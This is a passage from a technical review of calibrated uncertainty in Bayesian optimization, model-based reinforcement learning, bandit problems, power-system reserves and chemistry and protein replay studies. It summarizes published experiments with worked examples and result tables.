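where $o_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell at or below the quantile and 0 if it fell above, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $p=0.95$ and $\eta=0.1$, an outcome above the quantile raises $q$ by 0.095 and one below lowers it by 0.005. The update works in the same way as adaptive conformal inference, but it corrects the whole distribution instead of one interval.

For any sequence of outcomes, the share that falls below the corrected quantile differs from $p$ by at most $(1+\eta)/(\eta T)$ after $T$ rounds. With $\eta=0.1$, the bound is 0.44 after 25 rounds, which is too loose to be useful in a short search. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the correction coarser. For a model that reports a standard deviation of 0.20 when the true value is 0.50, the right $q$ for the 95% quantile is 99.998%. Steps of 0.095 would often carry $q$ past 1, where the quantile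 is infinite. The theorem also does not bound regret.

Deshpande and colleagues applied the correction to leave-one-out forecasts from a Gaussian process. They usually started each search from three or five random points, and they averaged the results over five runs. Their baselines included the ordinary search, several transformations ("warpings") of the inputs or outputs, and an ensemble of five Gaussian processes. The table shows the average lowest value found, so lower is better.

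| Function | Ordinary search | Recalibrated search | Best other baseline | Runs won against ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1 variable | −0.99 | −4.98 | −6.02, output warping | 4 of 5 |
| Ackley, 2 variables | 12.36 | 6.00 | 6.01, ensemble | 4 of 5 |
| Cosines, 2 variables | −1.597 | −1.598 | −1.599, output warping | 4 of 5 |
| Alpine, 10 variables | 15.51 | 12.54 | 13.53, output warping | 3 of 5 |

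Recalibration can help a search escape a local minimum, as it did on the Forrester function, which has a shallow valley on the left and a deep one on the right. In the run that Deshpande and colleagues plotted, the three starting points missed the deep valley. The ordinary search stayed in the shallow one because its intervals elsewhere were too narrow. The recalibrated search had widened its intervals by the twelfth step and then found the deep valley. Its average result of −4.98 across runs is about what four such successes and one failure would give. Output warping, however, reached −6.02 in every run.

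Five runs are weak evidence for the size of these gains. If two methods are equally good, a given one will win at least four of five runs 19% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues also tested seven other functions with 25 steps each, comparing the area under the curve of best results, which is smaller for faster searches. Recalibration reduced the area by 10% to 16% on three functions and changed it by 3% or less on three others. It increased the area by 12% on the last function, which has sharp edges that a Gaussian process models poorly. In tests on machine-learning models, recalibration reached a lower error in about half the steps on one set of images but did not help on another. On a model of news topics, the average result was better with recalibration, but the error bars overlapped heavily.

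It is also unclear which recalibrator produced the numbers in the table. They are identical to those Deshpande and Kuleshov reported a year earlier for a different procedure, which used a second Gaussian process to learn the correction. The numbers may therefore reflect the benefit of leave-one-out recalibration in general more than the benefit of the online update.

Deshpande and colleagues ran a separate test in the related paper on recalibration against an adversary, whose method the previous section described. They ran five searches per function, using a confidence-bound rule and the same three starting points each time. On the two-variable six-hump camel function, recalibration lowered the average lowest value from −0.378 to −1.029, a difference of more than four standard errors. The average also fell on the other three functions, from 9.9 to 8.3, from 14.6 to 10.9 and from 13.9 to 12.2,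 but none of these differences exceeded 1.6 standard errors. Because the starting points were fixed, the results may not carry over to other starting points.

Conformal Bayesian optimization, which Stanton, Maddox and Wilson proposed in 2023, also corrects intervals inside a search. It uses conformal prediction sets and weights past results to account for how the program selects test points. Deshpande and colleagues found that their own method did better in a comparison with a confidence-bound rule.

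### Calibration below the best result

The corrections above aim at calibration over the whole distribution, but expected improvement uses only the part below the best result so far. *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Pion and Vazquez, 2026) therefore aims to calibrate only that part. It considers functions that a program can measure exactly and splits calibration below a threshold $t$ into two conditions.

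Occurrence calibration concerns how much probability lies below the threshold. Draw a setting $X$ at random from the whole search space. The predicted probability of a value below $t$ should then equal, on average, the share of settings whose value really is below $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(t\mid X)\big]=P\big(f(X)\le t\big),$$

where $F(t\mid x)$ is the predicted probability that the value at $x$ is $t$ or less. If 4% of designs have an injury score below 1.00 but the model gives them an average probability of 1%, it underestimates the chance of improvement fourfold.

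Thresholded calibration concerns how the probability is spread out below the threshold. Among the settings whose value really is below $t$, the ratio

$$U=\frac{F(f(X)\mid X)}{F(t\mid X)}$$

should be uniform between 0 and 1. Take design B from the earlier example, with mean 1.40 and standard deviation 0.50, and suppose that its true score is 0.70. The model gives it a 21% chance of scoring below 1.00 and an 8% chance of scoring below 0.70, so the ratio is 0.38. If the model is overconfident and reports a standard deviation of 0.20, the chances are 2.3% and 0.02%, and the ratio is 0.01. Many ratios close to zero mean that the model underestimates how large the improvements can be.

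A program cannot check either condition at the current best value, because it has no results below it. Pion and Vazquez set the threshold higher, at the value that the lowest 5% of results fall below, and keep the previous threshold if too little of the space appears to lie below the new one. Their method, called tcGP, keeps the Gaussian process's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ but replaces the normal distribution of the standardized error $z=(f-m)/s$ with one whose density is proportional to

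$$e^{-|z/\lambda|^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the width, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the tails fall off. A value of $\beta=2$ gives the normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. After each evaluation, the program predicts every result from the others and chooses the $\lambda$ and $\beta$ that minimize

$$\sup_{0\le u\le1}\big|G(u)-\kappa u\big|,$$

where $G(u)$ is the share of the ratios at or below $u$, and $\kappa$ is the average predicted probability below $t$ divided by the actual share. At $u=1$ this gap is $|1-\kappa|$, so a small value requires both conditions to hold approximately. Since a search tests some regions much more densely than others, the program gives results from crowded regions less weight.

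The new distribution still has an explicit formula for expected improvement. Pion and Vazquez proved that if the kernel's settings are fixed and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay within bounds, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point. The proof does not cover searches that re-estimate the kernel's settings as they run, which Bull showed can fail.

The experiments began with ten random points per variable and used 100 different starts for each function. Pion and Vazquez measured progress by the share of the search space with values below the best one found, which shrinks toward zero as a search succeeds. They compared tcGP with the ordinary Gaussian process and three other methods:

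- a Gaussian process that the program calibrates over the whole space in a similar way,
- the online recalibration of Deshpande and colleagues,
- the relaxed Gaussian process, which Petit, Bect and Vazquez introduced in 2025.

An ordinary Gaussian process must pass through every noise-free result. The relaxed version drops this requirement for results above a threshold, so very poor results have less influence on its predictions near the optimum.

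Calibrating over the whole space did not consistently improve on the ordinary Gaussian process. Online recalibration gave results close to the ordinary search on every function except Ackley. Both tcGP and the relaxed Gaussian process did better than the ordinary one on Goldstein–Price, Dixon–Price and Rosenbrock. The relaxed version was the best on these smoother functions but took more computation, and tcGP was the best on Ackley. Results were similar in further tests with up to 20 variables, some of which used a confidence-bound rule. The gains were small where the ordinary Gaussian process was already competitive.

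Pion and Vazquez also tried enforcing each condition alone. On Goldstein–Price, occurrence calibration alone did about as well as the full method, and both did better than thresholded calibration alone. On Ackley, neither condition alone improved on the ordinary search, and thresholded calibration slowed it down. A model can rank outcomes below the threshold correctly but assign them far too little total probability, which keeps expected improvement too low.

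### Tempered posteriors

Instead of correcting predictions afterward, Li and Luo change how the surrogate learns from each result. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible function. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 first:

$$p_\alpha(f\mid D)\propto p(f)\,p(D\mid f)^{\alpha}.$$

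With normal noise, this is the same as dividing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by $\alpha$, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 multiplies the model's noise variance by ten.

Tempering raises the standard deviation mainly where the program has data, which is where Li and Luo expect a concentrated search to become overconfident. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant would change it everywhere. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and the program has tested one point, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. With $\alpha=0.1$, tempering raises the standard deviation at that point from 0.05 to 0.16, but far away it stays at 1. Tempering also moves the predicted mean slightly toward the prior mean.

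In the toy maximization described earlier, the best observed value after ten steps was 0.968 with $\alpha=0.1$, 0.819 with $\alpha=0.5$, and 0.817 with the ordinary posterior. The search with $\alpha=0.1$ had sampled near a peak, but the true maximum is 0.929, so at least 0.039 of its best value came from measurement noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. Comparing the true values at the tested points would have been more informative.

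Li and Luo also proved a bound on cumulative regret for a family of acquisition rules that includes expected improvement. Leaving out constants and the dependence on the confidence level, it is of order

$$\kappa\left(B+\sqrt{\alpha(\gamma_T+\log T)}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T\,T}{\log(1+\alpha/\sigma^2)}},$$

where $\kappa$ now depends mainly on the acquisition rule, $B$ limits the function's norm and $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain of the tempered model. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise. It can increase the part that contains $B$, because a model that discounts its data too heavily learns the function too slowly. With $\sigma=1$, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the factor $1/\sqrt{\log(1+\alpha/\sigma^2)}$ by 2.7, though a smaller $\gamma_T$ offsets some of this. If the rule scores options only by their probability of improvement,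 the bound gains another factor of order $\sqrt T$ and no longer guarantees that average regret falls.

In practice, the program has to choose $\alpha$ itself. It compares the errors of its past predictions with the errors it expected:

$$\hat\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of }(s^2+\hat\sigma^2)}{\text{average of }(s^2+e^2)}}\right\},$$

where $s$ is the reported standard deviation, $\hat\sigma^2$ the estimated noise variance and $e$ the actual prediction error. If $s$ is 0.20, the noise variance is 0.01 and the typical error is 0.50, $\hat\alpha$ is 0.42, and the model assumes 2.4 times as much noise. Since $\hat\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, the rule never responds to excessively wide intervals by making the model trust its data more than usual. The regret bound applies only to a fixed $\alpha$, not to this rule.

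Li and Luo tested the rule on 47 functions, some of them in both five and ten dimensions, for a total of 61 problems. They ran each search five times with a noise standard deviation of 2 and a budget of ten evaluations per variable after the starting points. They compared tempering with ordinary updating for three acquisition rules and four kinds of noise. Tempering did better on more problems in nine of the twelve comparisons and tied in one. Its advantage was clearest with expected improvement and normal noise, where it did better on 39 problems and worse on 17 (one-sided $p=0.005$). With noise that was larger near the optimum, it did better on 36 and worse on 18 ($p=0.013$). Results were mixed for heavy-tailed noise.

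These counts measure how often tempering helped, but not by how much. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve comparisons, a result needs a $p$-value below about 0.004 to be significant at the 5% level, and the smallest $p$-value is just above this threshold. Still, the broad range of functions makes a general advantage more plausible than a few selected examples would.

### Sample size

Differences in the number of starting points explain part of the disagreement. Deshpande and colleagues varied this number on the Forrester function and measured the area under the curve of best results.

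| Starting points | Ordinary search | Recalibrated search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.281 | −19% |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.056 | −9% |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.072 | −2% |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.083 | +1% |

The benefit disappears with ten starting points, the number that Foldager and colleagues used in every search. With only three points, a search can easily miss the best valley and need wider intervals to find it, while ten points on a function of one variable are likely to include one in or near it. This fits Deshpande and Kuleshov's remark that the two methods performed similarly when a starting point happened to be close enough to the optimum. However, the evidence comes from five runs on one function, and ten points in ten dimensions still leave most of the space unexplored.

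A small sample also makes the correction unreliable. A perfectly calibrated model tested on ten cases has an expected calibration error of about 0.017 from chance alone, which is more than the Gaussian process's error of 0.014 on the tuning problems. Early in a search, recalibration would therefore mostly fit noise. By 100 cases the chance error is only 0.0017, and the ensemble's error of 0.037 was large enough to detect much sooner, yet recalibration still made the ensemble worse. Another likely reason is that the omitted results come mostly from the region where the search concentrated, while the test cases come from everywhere.

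But sample size cannot explain why regret rose on the test functions in the earlier version, where recalibration improved calibration. The success of tcGP, which relies on even fewer results, also counts against this explanation. In the tcGP experiments, a four-variable search starts with 40 points, only two of which lie below the 5% threshold. tcGP works with so few partly because it estimates only two parameters and because the occurrence condition uses the predicted probabilities at all 40 points.

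The number of repeated runs matters too. Pion and Vazquez tested online recalibration with 100 starts per function and mostly found no clear difference from the ordinary search. Because their searches also began with more points than those in the five-run tests, their result suggests that the gains in the five-run tests depend on a poor start, but doesn't show that those gains were due to chance.

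### Noise and the acquisition rule

Differences in noise do not account for the conflicting results on recalibration. Foldager and colleagues added only a little noise to their test functions, and Pion and Vazquez added none, yet both found that calibration over the whole space brought no consistent gain. Noise does affect which remedies are available. Tempering works by changing the assumed noise, so it cannot be used if the model treats measurements as exact. Pion and Vazquez's method needs exact values, because a noisy measurement does not establish whether a setting's true value is below the threshold.

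The acquisition rule seems to affect how much calibration helps more than whether it helps. On the six-hump camel function, Deshpande and colleagues found that recalibration sped up the search with a confidence-bound rule, expected improvement and probability of improvement. Li and Luo found that tempering helped most with expected improvement when noise was high, and was especially helpful with probability of improvement when noise was low. Probability of improvement explores the least, so it can benefit the most from wider intervals.

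With a confidence-bound rule, it is also hard to separate the effect of better calibration from that of more exploration. Rescaling the standard deviations amounts to changing $\beta$, so a recalibrated search may win only because the original $\beta$ was too small for the problem. A fair comparison would tune $\beta$ for the ordinary search as well. Foldager and colleagues made a similar point about expected improvement in the earlier version of their paper. They noted that tuning the rule's exploration setting may be more useful than recalibrating the model if the only aim is a better balance of exploration.

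### Average and tail calibration

The difference between average and tail calibration explains more of the results. Once a search has found a value that only 0.1% of settings can beat, a random set of 5,000 test cases contains about five of those better settings. The model's intervals for such settings could be far too narrow without noticeably changing the calibration error. A correction can also improve calibration in the other 99.9% of the space without making the next choice any better, which may have happened in Foldager and colleagues' earlier experiments on test functions.

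The experiments of Pion and Vazquez test this explanation most directly, because they apply similar corrections to the same Gaussian process, once over the whole space and once below a threshold. Only the correction below the threshold gave gains on several functions. That correction also changes how much the search explores, since $\lambda$ multiplies every standard deviation. Tuning a constant multiplier for each function might achieve some of the same gains, but it would require many complete searches per function, whereas tcGP estimates $\lambda$ from the results of a single search.

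## Simulation experiments in control and repeated decisions

In the searches described so far, a poor choice wastes one evaluation. In a robot, a warehouse or a power grid, each action also changes the situation the controller faces when it chooses the next one. A program that learns to control such a system often fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A planner then uses the model to simulate many action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted result. Researchers call this approach model-based reinforcement learning.

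### How a planner exploits errors in its model

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut along a ledge. The shortcut reduces its total penalty by 5 units, but a fall adds 100. The model predicts that the robot will pass 0.30 m from the edge, and its real position varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. The chance of a fall is then 11.5%, so taking the shortcut increases the expected penalty. If the model's predicted standard deviation is 0.10 m, the calculated chance of a fall is only 0.13%. The planner therefore takes the shortcut every time, which increases the penalty by an average of 6.5 units per trip.

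Errors in the predicted means also do harm, because a planner that compares thousands of plans tends to pick ones that the model overrates. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it gets worse as the number of plans grows. If the errors are independent and the plans are equally good, the plan that looks best out of a thousand is overrated by an average of 3.24 standard deviations of the error.

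As long as the robot keeps learning, such mistakes tend to correct themselves. When it falls, the program adds the fall to its data, and the refitted model makes the shortcut look worse. An error that makes a good route look bad can last much longer, because the planner never sends the robot that way.

### Three steps of a linear system

Errors in one-step predictions accumulate over a plan. Take a system whose state is a single number that follows

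$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+e_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $e_t$ the model's prediction error. The factor 1.2 makes any deviation grow by 20% per step. If the planner fixes three actions in advance, its prediction of the final state is off by

$$1.44\,e_1+1.2\,e_2+e_3 .$$

If the three errors are independent with standard deviation $s$, their variances add, and the final error has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1.44^2+1.2^2+1}$, or $2.12s$. If the same error $e$ recurs at every step, as it would if the model omitted a steady wind, the final error is $3.64e$ and its standard deviation is $3.64s$.

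Many planners draw a new error at each simulated step, and so assume that errors are independent across steps. The table shows how often the resulting nominal 90% intervals contain the true state when the actual standard deviation of one-step errors is 0.50.

| Real errors | Reported one-step standard deviation | Coverage after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
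| Independent | 0.20 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Same at every step | 0.50 | 90% | 76% | 66% |
| Same at every step | 0.20 | 49% | 36% | 30% |

A model can therefore pass every one-step calibration check and still be overconfident about a plan. Even where coverage stays at 49%, the consequences of overconfidence grow with the distance. If the plan ends 1.0 unit short of a wall, the overconfident model predicts a 0.9% chance of collision, but the real chance is 17% with independent errors and 29% with a recurring one.

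### Recalibrated dynamics models

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) reported the first broad test of recalibration in such systems. After each round of experience, the program set aside part of the data, fitted the dynamics model to the rest, and fitted a recalibration curve to the reserved part. The planner then used the corrected model.

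One test was inventory planning for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A neural network predicted sales for the next five days. Each day the planner compared 5,000 random order sequences and placed the first order from the best one. The table gives results in units, averaged over ten trials, for three months of sales data not used to train the network. The simple rule keeps stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

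| | Recalibrated model | Original model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Demand not met | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. The recalibrated model ordered more, which doubled the waste but almost halved the shortages. The result depends on counting a spoiled unit and a missed sale equally. If a spoiled unit cost more than about 1.9 times as much as a missed sale, the original model would have had the lower total.

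Malik and colleagues also tested a confidence-bound rule on bandit problems in which the program gets some information about each case. Recalibration made no difference on two artificial data sets where rewards were linear, as the program assumed. On real data, where that assumption was wrong, recalibration raised total reward from 208 to 604 on census records and from 558 to 678 on forest types, both out of a possible 1,200. Total reward also rose from 131 to 199 on a second set of personal records. A gain on mushroom data was within the margin of error.

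The third test used three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a robot called HalfCheetah run. The baseline, an ensemble of neural networks, was then the leading method. The recalibrated version did at least as well on all three tasks, and on HalfCheetah it came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the baseline needed. On the pole task, the recalibrated model's intervals were narrower than the original's, and its predictions were more accurate, especially in early trials, so the gain did not come simply from wider intervals.

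The paper supports these results with a theorem that a calibrated model correctly predicts a policy's average value. But calibration on data from one policy doesn't show a planner which other policy is better. Suppose a robot turns left or right at random, always gaining 1 for left and losing 1 for right. A model that gives each result a 50% chance whatever the robot does is calibrated on these data, and it correctly predicts an average of zero. It also predicts zero for a robot that always turns left, which would earn 1 every time. Malik and colleagues also note that a badly calibrated model can still work if it ranks the actions correctly.

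### Approximate Bayesian methods in bandit problems

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared about fifty programs on problems made from eight real data sets. Most of the programs were versions of Thompson sampling with approximate distributions. In one problem, the program receives a mushroom's attributes and chooses whether to eat it. Eating a safe mushroom earns 5 points, and eating a poisonous one earns 5 or loses 35 with equal probability.

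They also built an artificial problem, the wheel, in which methods that explore too little do badly. Each round draws a random point in a circle. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2, and the other four usually give about 1.0. When the point falls in the outer ring, one of those four, depending on the quadrant, gives 50 instead. The numbers below are for a version in which 19% of points fall in the ring. They show total regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs.

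| Method | Mushrooms | Shuttle data | Forest types | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact distribution | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.3 |
| Linear model, narrow approximation | 3.5 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.4 |
| Linear model, wide approximation | 86.8 | 28.3 | 73.8 | 6.2 |
| Neural network, exact distribution for last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 4.3 |
| Neural network, no deliberate exploration | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 89.9 |
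| Ensemble of neural networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 90.6 |
| Neural network, variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 74.7 |

The greedy network did well on much of the real data, where the randomness of its training often provided enough exploration. On the wheel, it did little better than chance. A program that always took the safe action would score about 122, worse than random choice, because it would never collect the reward of 50. The ensemble did no better than the single network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that its members mostly agreed on the safe action, so their disagreement did not lead the program to try another. Random choices helped on the wheel, as expected from the theorems on occasional random tests. A greedy program with a linear model scored 109, but 46 when it chose at random 1% of the time and 19 when it did so 5% of the time.

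Both linear approximations simplify the exact distribution by ignoring correlations between the model's coefficients, but they differ in the standard deviation they give each coefficient. If two coefficients each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the wide approximation keeps the value 1 for each. The narrow one uses 0.44, the standard deviation each would have if the other were known. The narrow version did almost as well as the exact distribution on real data, and in a simulation with 20 options it did better. The wide version explored too much in many directions at once, and this problem became much worse when the number of input variables rose from 15 to 30. Foldager and colleagues later found the same asymmetry in Bayesian optimization, where widening intervals usually did more harm than narrowing them.

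In Riquelme and colleagues' experiments, the main problem with variational inference was incomplete training, rather than the overly narrow distributions it has a reputation for producing. They applied it to a linear model, for which they could compute the exact variational answer. The amount of training between decisions mattered far more than the difference between that answer and the true distribution, because the program was choosing actions using uncertainty estimates that were only partly fitted.

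They also point out that an approximate distribution can look accurate even when regret is already very high. If a program gets stuck on one action, the approximate and exact distributions will come to agree about that action because both have plenty of data on it, and both will stay close to the prior for the other actions.

In 2019 Phan and colleagues proved that small approximation errors can make Thompson sampling fail permanently, and Deshpande and colleagues developed a recalibration method that needs no held-out data. Some recent work calibrates for the errors that affect a particular decision rather than for the whole predictive distribution.

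### Calibrating the errors that change a plan's cost

Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, studied a vehicle moving along a line in one of two winds. The controller gets a probability $p$ of the stronger wind and commits to six control inputs. If a plan $a$ costs $J_1(a)$ in the stronger wind and $J_0(a)$ in the other, its predicted cost is $(1-p)J_0(a)+pJ_1(a)$. With $Y$ equal to 1 if the stronger wind occurs and 0 otherwise, this prediction is right on average for the chosen plans if

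$$\mathbb{E}\big[(J_1(a)-J_0(a))(Y-p)\big]=0 .$$

The condition weights each forecast error by how much the wind matters to the plan. Suppose the forecast gives the stronger wind a 50% chance in two equally common situations, where the true probabilities are 40% and 60%. The forecast is calibrated, but if the stronger wind adds 1 unit of cost in the first situation and 3 in the second, the controller underestimates its costs by 0.1 units on average.

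Preciado built a forecaster with this flaw, then corrected it using 10,000 simulated episodes. The correction lowered expected cost by only 0.119%, but perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have lowered it by only 0.13%. The chance of crossing a position limit rose from 5.62% to 5.88%. When he repeated the correction with 200 new data sets, cost fell every time, while the chance of crossing the limit rose in 115 cases, fell in 84 and stayed the same in one. The cost formula did not penalize crossing the limit.

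A second experiment used a more natural error. A logistic model learned the wind probabilities from 20,000 episodes but left out the vehicle's position and velocity, although both affected those probabilities. Preciado compared two corrections with ten coefficients each. One used the cost differences of the controller's own plans, and the other used only general features, namely the forecast signal, position, velocity, and their squares and products.

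| Forecast | Expected cost | Underestimate of cost | Chance of crossing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.020 | 0.123 | 6.2% |
| Controller-specific correction | 2.942 | −0.009 | 5.4% |
| General correction | 2.922 | −0.010 | 6.1% |
| True probabilities | 2.919 | 0 | 5.7% |

The original model would have passed an ordinary calibration check, since its forecasts differed from observed frequencies by only about half a percentage point on average, yet it underestimated the cost of its plans by 4%. Both corrections nearly removed that bias, even though they raised the ordinary calibration error to 1.4 and 2.0 points. The general correction cut costs by 3.2% and the controller-specific one by 2.6%, and the general one did better in all 200 repetitions. The comparison favored the general correction because its features included every term of the formula that generated the wind.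 Still, the experiment supports checking the cost of the chosen plans but not tailoring the correction to the controller.

Such a check holds only for the mix of situations it was run on. When Preciado made fast starts more common and slow ones rarer, the original model's underestimate grew from 0.12 to 0.22. The opposite change reduced it to 0.03. The wind probabilities in each situation did not change. After either correction, the bias stayed below 0.015 over the whole range.

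### Prediction sets for power reserves

A grid operator has to keep enough reserve capacity to cover errors in wind and solar forecasts. The operator can build a prediction set for the output of all the plants together and find the cheapest schedule that works for every outcome in the set. If the set has 95% coverage, the schedule works at least 95% of the time, but it may also work for many outcomes outside the set.

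Suppose two wind farms have independent forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the reserve has to cover only their combined shortfall. A circle that contains 90% of outcomes has a radius of 2.15, and the worst combined shortfall inside it is 3.03. A reserve of 3.03 is sufficient 98.4% of the time. A reserve of 1.81 is enough for 90% reliability, and the circle whose worst combined shortfall is 1.81 contains only 56% of outcomes.

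In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) chose the size of the prediction set by counting failed schedules. Their program starts with the set that has the required coverage and tries smaller ones. For each size, it solves the scheduling problem again for past cases outside the set and counts how often the real outcome would have broken a generator or power line limit. On two test grids, with schedules made 15 minutes ahead, this method came within about three percentage points of the target reliability. Sets calibrated for coverage overshot the target by more than eleven points and led to higher operating costs.

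The smaller sets lose a formal guarantee. Conformal methods of this kind assume that enlarging the set never causes more failures, but a larger set also changes the schedule, and the new schedule can fail where the old one did not. Stratigakos and colleagues found that failures usually fell as the set grew, so the search works in practice. Anyone who checked only the sets' coverage would also think them overconfident, although they are the right size for this decision.

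### Pessimism when no new data can be collected

Sometimes a program has to make decisions using only old records, as when a hospital derives a treatment rule from past cases. Researchers call the sequential version of this problem offline reinforcement learning. Exploration has no value here, because the program won't learn from the result. A common policy is deliberate pessimism, which means picking the option with the lowest $m+\beta s$ when lower values are better. The exploring rule picks the option with the lowest $m-\beta s$ instead.

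The sign change reverses the effect of a narrow interval. Suppose a familiar option is known to cost 1.00. Ten untested options each have a true cost of 1.20, but the model estimates these costs with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.50.

| Rule | Reported standard deviation | Chance of choosing an untested option |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean | any | 99% |
| Lowest mean plus two standard deviations | 0.20 | 71% |
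| Lowest mean plus two standard deviations | 0.50 | 8% |

In the earlier loop with two designs, overconfidence made the program ignore the unfamiliar option, whereas here it makes the program choose an option whose estimate is too favorable. A loop that made this mistake would lose 0.20, observe the true cost and then choose differently. With fixed data, the program may apply the bad choice to every later case before anyone reviews it.

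Simeone formally justifies pessimism for one-time decisions. For an agent that wants the best outcome it can secure with, say, 90% probability, the best action is always the one with the best worst case over some set with 90% coverage. If the agent has only limited data, it can instead pick the action with the best worst-case average across all distributions that fit the data. Neither result covers a sequence of actions. In the three-step system above, a planner that set its safety margin by assuming that one-step errors are independent would not be cautious enough if the errors recurred.

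Planning for the worst case also raises the average cost when the model is good. Preciado tested a controller that ignored the forecast and minimized the higher of its costs in the two winds. It crossed the position limit in 4.2% of episodes instead of 5.6%, but its average cost was 11% higher.

### What the simulations leave out

A simulator has to produce a result for any action the program might take, which requires simplifying assumptions. Malik and colleagues treated past sales as demand, but sales cannot exceed stock, so the records understate demand on days when a shop ran out. They also assumed that customers would come back the next day even if they had found an empty shelf.

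Riquelme and colleagues shuffled the order of their cases before each run, which removed seasonal patterns, trends and any effect of one decision on the next case. Preciado knew how common each situation was and let the controller commit to all six inputs at once. A real controller would revise its plan after every step, and its actions would change which situations it faced later.

A simulated robot can also fall without damage and start again in the next trial, so a method can look efficient after thousands of falls. An operator who had to pay for each fall would limit exploration from the start, and the program would then have even less data on the actions for which its predictions are most likely to be wrong.

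## Laboratory studies and reports from deployed systems

Outside simulations, the strongest evidence comes from replay studies, in which researchers hide the results for already measured candidates and let a program choose the order in which to reveal them. Because the researchers know every result, they can work out what the program missed. Live campaigns in automated laboratories are more realistic but offer fewer comparisons, and a company's account of its own failure is weaker evidence still.

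Little of this evidence measures intervals. Three of the replay studies below compare stated uncertainty with outcomes. The live campaigns and the business case mostly provide results such as film quality and financial losses, which do not show how often an interval contained the true value.

### Replays on measured molecules and proteins

Tom, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with Dionysus*, replayed searches on six sets of 150 to 1,870 molecules. For the three sets with numerical outcomes, they measured calibration by the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal,

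$$A=\int_0^1|C(q)-q|\,dq,$$

where $C(q)$ is the coverage of central intervals with nominal level $q$. The area is zero for a calibrated model and cannot exceed 0.5. One of the published values is 0.628, so the areas are safer as a ranking of models than as exact amounts.

The table shows results for 1,116 molecules with measured solubility in water. Each search for the least soluble molecules started from a random 5% of the set and used a confidence-bound rule. A hit is a molecule in the least soluble tenth, and the counts are averages over 30 runs.

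| Model | Variation explained on test set | Miscalibration area | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of decision trees | 0.915 | 0.031 | 88.2 |
| Gaussian process | 0.934 | 0.120 | 87.6 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.908 | 0.166 | 37.9 |
| Neural network with Gaussian-process output | 0.918 | 0.347 | 31.4 |
| Random choice | – | – | 25.5 |
| Graph network with Gaussian-process output | 0.911 | 0.055 | 17.2 |

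The Gaussian process had four times the miscalibration area of the decision trees but found as many hits. The graph network was the second-best calibrated model but did worse than random choice. This is partly because Tom and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration after training on 70% of the molecules, or about 780, while the searches began with about 56. The neural models needed roughly 300 molecules to predict well, so their test scores are a poor guide to the early choices in a search.

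Tom and colleagues also varied the weight on uncertainty for the two best models. Weighting uncertainty one-third as heavily as the prediction gave the most effective search for the lowest solubility, although ignoring uncertainty found hits faster. Choosing only the most uncertain molecules produced more accurate and better-calibrated models but a poorer search. Foldager and colleagues saw the same trade-off on standard test functions. The searches on the three yes-or-no data sets ignored uncertainty, so they do not show whether using it helps.

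With small samples, intervals were sometimes too wide rather than too narrow. When Tom and colleagues tested models across groups of structurally different molecules, the Gaussian process's intervals became too wide as the researchers added groups to the training data, which increased its calibration error.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025) compared seven methods on data from 8,733 variants of an antibody-binding protein, 27,951 proteins with measured heat stability and 284,009 variants of a virus's outer shell. They counted how often the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations, a nominal 95% interval, contained the measured value. No method did well on every data set. Networks with variational inference in the last layer often had narrow intervals and low coverage, while Bayesian linear regression often had wide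 intervals and high coverage. Ensembles were often among the most accurate networks but also among the worst calibrated. When the test proteins differed most from the training proteins, most methods' stated uncertainties had almost no rank correlation with their actual errors, so they could not identify the doubtful predictions.

In the replayed searches for the 100 best proteins, using uncertainty never beat choosing the proteins with the highest predictions. A confidence-bound rule usually did about as well as this greedy choice, and Thompson sampling usually fell between greedy and random choice. Greenman and colleagues suggest that either the uncertainty estimates are not good enough or these problems are simple enough to solve without exploration.

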